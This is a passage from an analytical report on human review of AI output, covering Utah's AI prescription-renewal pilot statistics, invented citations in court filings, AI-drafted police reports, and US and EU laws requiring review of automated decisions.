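Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and with about 85% of its decisions overall. When they disagreed with a renewal, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result to confirm that the drug was still suitable.

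A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Either the first or the second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals, so the second must have approved about 43 of the 65 disputed ones. If the second physician was always right, the first reviewers delayed about two sound renewals for each one that needed more information. That may still be worthwhile, since a short delay often does less harm than a wrong prescription. In stage 2, renewals that neither physician would have approved would reach the pharmacy before anyone questioned them. At the rate of the first five months, that would happen with about 30 in every 1,000 renewals.

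The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only the disputed renewals got a second review, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Suppose each physician independently asks for more information about a random 9% of renewals. At least one of two physicians would then approve 99% of renewals, but both would approve only 83%. To estimate how many of the 655 undisputed renewals a second physician would question, the state needs to have a second physician review some of them too.

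The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which benefits when they agree with its software, though they still questioned 65 of every 720 renewals. Utah may remove a safeguard because of these figures, so it should get them from people with no stake in the result. The office has started an independent review.

Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. The 91% from live renewals is more relevant, because those 500 cases were urgent-care video visits for new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a long-standing drug still suits the patient. The company's study, which both of its founders co-wrote, also seems to have defined a match generously. The AI's leading diagnosis agreed with the physician's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 18% the treatment plans counted as matching although the diagnoses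 differed.

Other early evidence is mildly reassuring. State officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for Utah's medical board, that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. According to the office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely.

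### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If each renewal independently has a chance p of a serious error, the chance of finding none in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 250 cases contain no serious errors, the limit is 1.2%, as it was for the bank's test payments. With 1,000 such cases, it is 0.3%. One serious error among the 250 would raise the limit from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

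Suppose the system makes one serious error in every 5,000 renewals, such as renewing a blood thinner for someone who has started to bleed.

| Renewals reviewed | 95% upper limit if all are clean | Chance of seeing no error at a true rate of 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 78% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 5% |

This system would probably get through the first two stages without a visible failure. If it then handled 100,000 renewals a year, it would make about 20 serious errors. A 10% sample would include about two of them, with a 12% chance of including none. If reviewers caught only a third of the errors in the sample, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, they would have about a 50% chance of catching none all year.

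The upper limit also assumes that the cases are independent, which is a weakness when the cases are prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second prescription, and sometimes a third. If 250 prescriptions came from 100 people, and the serious errors came from facts about the person, such as kidney disease that the AI failed to ask about, the limit would be closer to 3% than to 1.2%. For a single drug, six renewals without a serious error rule out only error rates above about 39%.

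The limit also doesn't apply to a system that has changed. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often physicians had found it overly cautious. Suppose a new setting approved all 87 of the overly cautious escalations in the table, along with a tenth of the 193 that physicians had agreed with. About 18% of the newly approved renewals would then have needed a physician's review. The earlier 250 cases would provide no evidence about this group, because the old version never approved any of them. The state said in its published data sheet that it was not rushing to reduce overcaution. If it allows such a change, it should require a new test on the kinds of cases affected.

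### What physicians and the AI can both miss

Agreement between physicians and the AI would be weak evidence of safety even with many more cases, because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it, the AI may recommend a harmful renewal and the physician may agree. As with a drafted note, the reviewer can't see what the source material left out.

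The *Policy Memorandum* states that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but lacks the test results, diagnoses and doctors' notes in a full medical record. A prescription may still look active even though a specialist stopped the drug at a recent visit. The office acknowledges that the missing clinical history matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

Physician review doesn't solve this unless the physician can get more information. The office considered requiring patients to either share their records or book a free video appointment. It decided against this partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and some of them may need the service most. It recommended that Doctronic instead encourage patients to do one or the other, and note why any of them refuse.

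Physicians are also an imperfect standard, and the harm from a wrong renewal may take months to appear, as interval cancers do. The five-month results measured physicians' opinions, not what happened to patients. The absence of reported incidents is only weak evidence of safety, because someone has to connect an illness with a renewal before reporting it.

Failing to renew a prescription can also be dangerous. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. It also describes ordinary clinics in which a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient. An AI system that asks every patient about side effects might do better, even if it makes some mistakes.

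The most useful study would therefore compare patients who use the AI with similar patients who renew in the usual way, counting missed doses as well as harmful prescriptions. Random assignment would be best, because patients who choose an AI service may be younger or healthier than others. The pilot has no such comparison yet. After three months, the office did not have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most outcome measures for the later stages.

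### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that a clinician needs to reassess the patient at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without reassessment may spend months or years on outdated treatment. They also complained that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was live.

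The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to look at the results as they came in.

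This is a good defence of stage 1, but the board's main objection applies to the later stages, when a patient could receive a renewal that no clinician had considered. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, raised a similar concern in May, arguing that the state should not treat renewals as low-risk administrative work. The board may have overstated how carefully doctors handle refills now, but poor practice in some clinics is a reason to hold the AI to a higher standard than those clinics meet.

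The criticism did change the pilot. The state removed two drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The memorandum also proposed new rules for other risky drugs:

- Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, recent or planned procedures and newly started painkillers that interact with it. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician.
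- Patients on these drugs would get only 30 days' supply at first, see a physician after about 90 days and need current laboratory results on file.
- The AI could never renew a short course of steroids by itself.

These rules are probably a better use of physicians' time than having them reread the AI's questionnaire, because an examination or a kidney test can reveal something new. The software can also check every time whether a test result is on file, which a busy reviewer might forget to do.

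Responsibility for errors is less clear. A licensed physician's name will appear on every prescription, including those that no physician has read. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged, but in the signed agreement the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and the office has told companies not to disclaim liability broadly. It proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Naming a physician on the prescription does not catch errors, though it may help an injured patient find someone to hold responsible.

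### Where the pilot stands

Utah has not yet removed any physician review. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in stage 1 seven months after its announcement. In October, a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The clean safety record so far therefore reflects the the combined work of the AI and its reviewers.

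The 12-month agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the office extended it. Neither a decision on an extension nor the results of the independent review appear to have been public by early November.

The state has also approved other pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that in one, Nolla Health's AI began prescribing eight acne creams and gels in October. A physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. A hundred cases without an error would put an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, much weaker than Doctronic's 1.2%. This weaker limit is defensible because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla also met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the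 board will oversee the reviews.

Another company, August AI, will handle renewals for about 148 drugs, starting with the lower-risk ones. Its agreement includes third-party evaluation from the start, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that licensed prescribers will check refills before release in the early phases and after release in later ones. August AI also needs written approval before it reduces human oversight.

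### How much evidence would be enough

Few critics of autonomous prescribing have quantified the evidence they want. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said AI tools practising medicine alone should be held to "very high standards, just as humans are", as quoted by HealthDay. He doubted that they could meet such standards, but gave no error rate or sample size. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by TechTarget, wants a licensing system with common standards of readiness. Utah's slides for the board include a version of this idea, in which the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training and the state would then monitor it through a "digital residency". The slides also list the option of requiring evidence from structured clinical trials.

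Utah says the evidence should increase with the harm a wrong answer could do and the difficulty of undoing it. A regulator can use the 3/n rule to calculate how much evidence to require. Accepting one serious error in 1,000 renewals would require about 3,000 cases without a serious error, and accepting only one in 10,000 would require about 30,000. Utah's amended rule instead requires 250 prescriptions in every medication group, whether the group contains vitamins or blood thinners.

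Few pilot programs could afford to have physicians check 30,000 renewals in advance. For the most dangerous drugs, Utah could keep physician visits and laboratory tests in place and follow patients through hospital and pharmacy records. It could let the AI renew vitamin prescriptions on its own much sooner.

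## Court filings and police reports: checking generated text before signing

A lawyer who signs a court filing, or an officer who signs a police report, vouches for every statement in it, even if a language model wrote the text. The signature is the main safeguard in both settings, and its value depends on what the signer checked.

### The duty behind a lawyer's signature

US lawyers had to check their filings long before language models existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. Carla Wale, who directs a law library in Washington state, says in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that lawyers must read the cases an AI tool suggests.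 Florida explicitly requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers filed briefs without checking that the cases they cited existed. The briefs cited 15 decisions that did not exist and included eight invented quotations. Looking up the citations in a legal database would have revealed the problem. The lawyers then deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported, without checking that anything else supported them. In December 2025 the court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company.

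The court fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and permanently dismissed his clients' claims (Cringely, 2026, *The Cases That Don't Exist*). With the other side's costs, the total reached $110,204 by March 2026.

Checking a citation requires a source other than the model that produced it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem of invented citations famous, the lawyers responded to doubts about their citations by submitting copies of the decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that ChatGPT had also invented those copies.

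### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. It held 2,334 in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

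Cases usually come to light because an opponent or a judge looks up a citation and can't find it. Cringely describes a retired Air Force colonel who was suing over his health coverage without a lawyer and noticed that a Justice Department brief did not sound like the law it quoted. Judges' orders can contain errors too. In October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order included a nonexistent decision and declarations from fictitious people. A law clerk had used generative AI, and the judge said the draft should never have been filed, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

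The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many errors go unnoticed. Suppose that lawyers and litigants use AI in 100,000 filings, that 2% of these contain an invented case, and that courts identify a fifth of those in written decisions. The database would gain 400 entries. It would also gain 400 if people used AI in 400,000 filings and only 0.5% contained an invented case.

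This also makes trends hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. He may be right, but the recent counts are incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, when it held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from before October. Opponents and judges may also be missing more errors as they become subtler.

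British counts differ for similar reasons. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by a barrister, had reached 100 entries for the whole UK by October, but it includes suspected and disputed cases and goes back several years. Lee warns that the collection does not show which groups make more errors.

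Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". That is reasonable given the number of documents courts receive, but the comparison is little help in estimating how often filings written with AI are wrong.

### Three checks with different costs

Reviewing a generated brief involves three different checks:

| Question | How to answer it | Cost | Review to require |
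|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | Look it up in a legal database | Low; software can do much of it | Every citation, after the last edit |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the relevant parts of the decision | Moderate to high | A qualified person reads each authority |
| Is anything relevant missing? | Search the law independently | Close to redoing the research | Separate research, ideally before reading the draft |

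Checking that a case exists is quick enough to do for every citation, and checking only a sample would not be enough. If each of 30 citations has a 1% chance of being invented, a brief has a 26% chance of containing at least one invented case. Companies now sell software that scans a brief and flags cases that may not exist. A person still has to look up the flagged cases, because the software's database may lack a real but obscure decision.

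The timing of the check also matters. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) describes a Maryland law firm whose lawyers researched their cases in Westlaw, a standard legal database, and then used an AI tool to edit the briefs. The tool introduced errors into the quotations, which a check before the edit would not have caught.

People may also not realise that they need to check for AI errors. An English prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court in 2026, and the reference apparently came from an AI answer shown during an ordinary web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A rule that covers every citation would cover a case like this, which a rule limited to work "prepared with AI" could miss.

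Checking whether a case supports a claim takes much longer. At ten minutes per decision, 30 citations would take five hours. LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 20% were false quotations and 26% misrepresented real cases, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Software that looked up every case and compared every quotation could in principle catch the invented citations and false quotations, which made up nearly three quarters of these errors. It would be much less reliable at catching misrepresented cases, because that requires legal judgement.

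Lawyers who use specialist research tools still need to read the cited sources. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it cited a real source that did not support its claim, so checking only that the sources exist would miss many of these errors. The products have changed since the tests, and the rates may be lower now.

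None of LawDistrict's categories covers omissions, although professional rules do. A US lawyer generally has to tell the court about a directly opposing decision from a controlling court if the other side has not mentioned it. Relins and Birks's argument that review means repeating the work is most persuasive here, because a lawyer can't find a missing decision by checking the citations in the draft. In court, the opponent has a reason to search for what the brief left out, but this offers much less protection when the opponent has no lawyer.

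A litigant can use AI to generate a long filing in minutes, which shifts some of this work to the judge and the opponent, who have to read it. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, complained to the Guardian that judges now receive "a rambling 60 pages" from an AI where a lawyer would have written three.

Courts disagree about whether to require disclosure of AI use. Labels could help a judge decide which briefs to examine more closely. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist interviewed by KIOS, expects the labels to become useless as AI becomes part of most office software, because nearly every document would carry one. A duty to check each authority would still be useful then. Courts can also encourage lawyers to report errors before anyone else finds them by punishing candid lawyers less. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have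 been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

No opposing party checks a police report when the officer signs it. A supervisor may approve it without having been at the scene, and prosecutors may use it to decide on charges. A defence lawyer might compare it with the video months later, or never if the defendant pleads guilty.

Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that drafts police reports. The software transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with gaps for the officer to fill in before editing and signing it. Because the tool works only from audio, it can't include something the officer saw unless somebody mentioned it aloud. The officer has to add missing facts from memory as well as correct false ones.

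Utah and California both regulate police reports written with AI. Utah's SB 180, from 2025, requires a disclaimer on any report written wholly or partly with generative AI, and the author must certify that they have read the report and checked its accuracy. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, also requires disclosure, and the officer must sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. California agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

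California's record-keeping rules probably add more than the signature requirement, since officers were already responsible for the accuracy of their reports. An auditor can compare the first draft, the final version and the footage to see which errors the officer corrected and which got through. The agency could use a random sample of reports to estimate what share of errors its officers catch. Physicians reviewing drafted messages caught only about a third. With Utah's signature alone, an auditor knows that an officer claimed to have read the report but can't tell how carefully.

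The time saving is uncertain too. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports in a medium-sized US department, and found that AI assistance did not significantly change how long officers took to write reports. Checking the drafts may have taken as long as writing them would have, or the officers may have needed more practice. The trial didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the reports got better, and newer versions of the software may perform differently.

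### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police used an AI assistant to gather facts. This was more dangerous because there was no recording to check them against. In October 2025 the force advised Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a council panel, on a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group decided that no away fans should attend. After heavy criticism, it asked the force for a written report so it could reconsider on 24 October.

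That report described a 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. In the official inquiry's preliminary findings, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) traced the false record to a search with Microsoft Copilot. The record can't explain the original ban, because it appeared in writing a week later. But in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter sent on 10 October, before the decision, contained questionable claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search.

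The most senior level of the force approved the report, so human review did take place. A reviewer with a list of fixtures could have found in a minute that the West Ham match never happened. Finding other mistakes required comparing the report with its sources. The report stated that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police told the inquiry that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in all and concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment. Reviewers who shared that bias were unlikely to question claims that fitted it.

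The force also left things out. It had intelligence that some local people were talking about arming themselves against the visiting fans, but the Committee found that the force's evidence to the advisory group focused heavily on the danger from the fans. Fact-checking every sentence in the report would not have revealed the omission.

Source records were the most important missing safeguard. If officers had attached a source to each claim, they would have found none for the West Ham match, and the official Dutch reports would have contradicted the claim about the river. Instead, an officer threw away his handwritten notes of the key meeting with Dutch police, and some of the material bypassed the force's intelligence unit. The chief constable told MPs in December that the false match came from "social media scraping" and in January that it came from a Google search. He corrected his account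 only after the inquiry had begun asking questions. Bot Mutiny describes a case with better evidence, in which a junior solicitor quoted a fictitious statute and an English insolvency judge traced the quotation by reading the solicitor's chat logs.

A limit on AI use, if followed, would have prevented the invented match, but not the exaggerations that came from people. It might not have been followed, since the Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's full report in September recommended strong quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence rather than a general ban. It also said that members of advisory groups should declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the output.

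Limits are also hard to enforce. From May 2025, Derbyshire's police force let officers use Copilot to draft reports and summarise information, but told them not to enter operational, sensitive or personal data. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), is investigating claims that a detective entered such data and used the tool to assess risk and justify decisions. In October the IOPC warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct by accident if their force's policy was unclear.

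For some documents, though, limiting the use of AI makes more sense than reviewing its output. In another English case, an officer gave Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, to secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A witness statement is useful because it records what the witness remembers, in their own words. If a witness signs a version that an AI has embellished, a reviewer who was not there can't tell which parts the witness remembers. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, has therefore recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements.

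## Colorado, California and the European Union: review required by type of decision

Some laws require human review because of how a decision affects a person, regardless of the technology used to make it. By contrast, US bank regulators excluded generative AI from SR 26-2, and the police laws in Utah and California cover only one kind of document. The table compares six laws on decisions about jobs, loans, medical care and similar matters. Two are European Union laws: the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data.

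| Law | Trigger | When a person reviews | What the reviewer needs | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software materially influences a decision that goes against someone in hiring, lending, housing or another listed field | Afterwards, on request, if commercially reasonable | Training, and power to approve, change or override | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| California's automated-decision rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Before the decision (which takes the system outside the rules) or on appeal | Ability to interpret the output, and power to change the decision | 1 January 2027 |
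| California SB 947 | An employer uses software to discipline or dismiss a worker | Before the decision | Other evidence that corroborates the output | 1 July 2027 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A health insurer wants to refuse care or payment as medically unnecessary | Before the refusal | A medical director's independent judgement | 1 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An organisation uses a high-risk AI system | While the system is in use | Competence, training, and power to override or stop the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
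| GDPR, Article 22 | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects | Usually afterwards, on request | Authority and competence to change the decision | 25 May 2018 |

### Colorado: review on request

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and to provide "meaningful human review", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

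The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it, but does not need the source code.

A company that declines to review a decision must justify its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). It can cite the cost of review or a shortage of qualified staff, but the harm to the consumer also counts.

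The state's August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), was much more detailed. It presumed that review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need, such as housing. It gave companies 45 days to finish a review and barred them from using automated decision technology to help with it. Where feasible, the reviewer had to be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. In its summary, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), the law firm Fisher Phillips judged that the draft went well beyond the statute. The department revised the draft before adopting final rules in November, so companies should check these details against the adopted text.

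The August draft also matched the type of review to what might have gone wrong. In one example, a landlord's software decides against renewing a lease partly because of violations that were not the tenant's fault. The software never had the information that cleared the tenant, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence rather than check the software. In another, the data are correct and the tenant has always paid on time, so the reviewer checks whether the software malfunctioned.

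A third example is harder to defend. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card because their credit score is too low, and the reviewer confirms only that the software worked properly. This shows that the software applied the shop's cutoff, but not that refusing this customer was sensible. Such a limited review also fits poorly with the act's requirement to consider primary evidence.

The act would not cover many of the systems in this report. It exempts most fraud prevention and most decisions by health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department does not think the act applies to state and local governments either. On that reading, a Colorado county could use a child-welfare score like Allegheny's without owing families a review under this law.

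### When Colorado can enforce its law

The department adopted the rules on 19 November. The Attorney General still had to issue a formal opinion before the state could publish them, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

Enforcement may take much longer. Elon Musk's xAI challenged Colorado's earlier AI law, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. The resulting court order also covers the new act, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). Under the order, the Attorney General can't investigate or prosecute any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until 17 December, to request the injunction, and might not do so.

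Suppose xAI files and the court rules on 1 March 2027. The state could not act against a company that ignored a request for review in January, but it could act against one that refused a request after 15 March if the court left the law in place. Nobody else can enforce the act, because it gives individuals no new right to sue.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a more predictable delay of at least 12 months after the final rules. The state had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", without defining them.

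### California: review as a way out of the rules

California's privacy regulations apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), another law firm's summary, sets out the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information
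- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules don't apply to a business that meets all three. Any other business has to tell people about the technology, explain on request how it works, and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to let them opt out if it offers a qualifying human appeal. These rules encourage businesses to have a capable reviewer in place before the decision, but also to claim they have one even when they don't.

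Zweifel-Keegan calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC* (2026). Suppose a manager sees software's scores for promotion candidates, then interviews every candidate and reads every file. California's rules don't apply if the manager meets the state's three conditions. Colorado's October draft would still presume that the scores had influenced the decision if the manager's choice matched them, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

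California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, is stricter about discipline and dismissal. An employer may not rely solely on software for these decisions, and a human reviewer must corroborate them with evidence such as personnel records or performance evaluations. According to National Law Review, the employer can't use the system at all if the reviewer can't independently verify its output.

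That last rule could be harder to meet for predictive systems than for generative ones. If a language model claims that an employee missed eight shifts, a reviewer can check the attendance records. But no record can verify a 70% chance that the employee will break the rules next year. The reviewer could verify the facts behind the score, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the rule.

### Before the decision or on appeal

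Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity, using independent medical judgement. The director can't rely solely on a recommendation from software, a colleague or any other source. The insurer can still approve claims automatically. This makes sense if a wrong refusal harms a patient much more than a wrong approval costs the insurer.

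Human review could become a formality if reviewers have too many cases. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system that let them sign off in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. A doctor working at that speed can't exercise independent judgement, even if the law requires it.

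Review on appeal takes less work but reaches fewer people. Suppose that a system rejects 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that a reviewer recognises 60% of wrongful rejections:

| Arrangement | Rejections reviewed | Wrongful rejections corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every rejection in advance | 1,000 | 60 |
| Appeals by 10% of people, whether or not the system was wrong | 100 | 6 |
| The same appeals, with new evidence that raises detection to 90% | 100 | 9 |
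| Appeals by half of those wrongly rejected and 5% of the rest, with the same new evidence | 95 | 45 |

Appeals work well in the last case because people with good grounds come forward. They work badly if people don't understand the explanation or never see it, as happened with Michigan's fraud questionnaires. Appeals also give people a chance to be heard, which advance review of a file usually doesn't.

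An appeal can also be decided too late to help. In Colorado, a rejected job applicant might wait 30 days for an explanation and, under the August draft, another 45 for the review. The draft would have suspended the adverse decision "where possible" in the meantime, but few employers are likely to hold a job open for 75 days.

### The EU's two laws

The AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and some biometric identification. Article 14 requires developers to design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

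This doesn't usually require someone to approve every output, so on-the-loop review could be enough for many uses. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

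The second check adds less if a blurred photograph misleads both people, much as the same difficult brain scans caused errors in all five of Stanford's monitoring models.

Most of these duties were originally due in August 2026. Legal 500 reports that an amending regulation has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

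Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

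A company cannot always avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by adding a person at the end. The EU's Court of Justice set a limit in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

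### One rejected applicant, two systems

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a warehouse manager job and interviews 20 people. One applicant ranks 230th. Either a predictive system scores her likely performance at 41 out of 100, or a language model writes that she has "limited leadership experience" and is weaker than most other applicants. A manager sees the ranking and rejects her.

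If this happened in Colorado, she would probably have the same rights in both versions. The October draft applied its presumption of influence to a tool that ranks applicants from "strongest" to "weakest" without a number. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had already proposed that an "inference" should include any opinion or characterisation the software produces. The employer would have to explain the rejection and review it on request. If 38 of the 380 rejected applicants asked for a review and each took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 13 hours, which would be hard to call commercially unreasonable.

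Explaining the rejection may be harder with the language model, because the fluent reasons it gives may not be what determined the ranking. Under the August draft, an employer breaks the law if it can't accurately explain the main reasons for the outcome.

She could lose these rights if the language model only summarised her application. Colorado's act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review of administrative processing. But a summary that left out her six years running a night shift could keep her from getting an interview, just as a low score could. The exclusion applies to any technology, but in practice it mostly exempts generative systems, whose omissions are especially hard for reviewers to notice.

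In the EU, both versions would be high-risk from December 2027 because the software evaluates job candidates. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the result depends on how the manager uses the ranking. If the employer rejects everyone ranked below 20th and nobody reads their applications, the decision is solely automated. The employer could argue that this was necessary. Europe's data protection authorities accept that argument, in guidelines finalised in 2018, for a company with tens of thousands of applications, but 400 is probably too few. If the manager reads the applications but almost always follows the ranking, Article 22 may still apply. The SCHUFA ruling concerned a probability score, but it depended on how strongly the lender relied on that score, so it could probably extend to a written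 assessment.

The type of system therefore changes the legal duty very little, but it does change what the reviewer needs to see:

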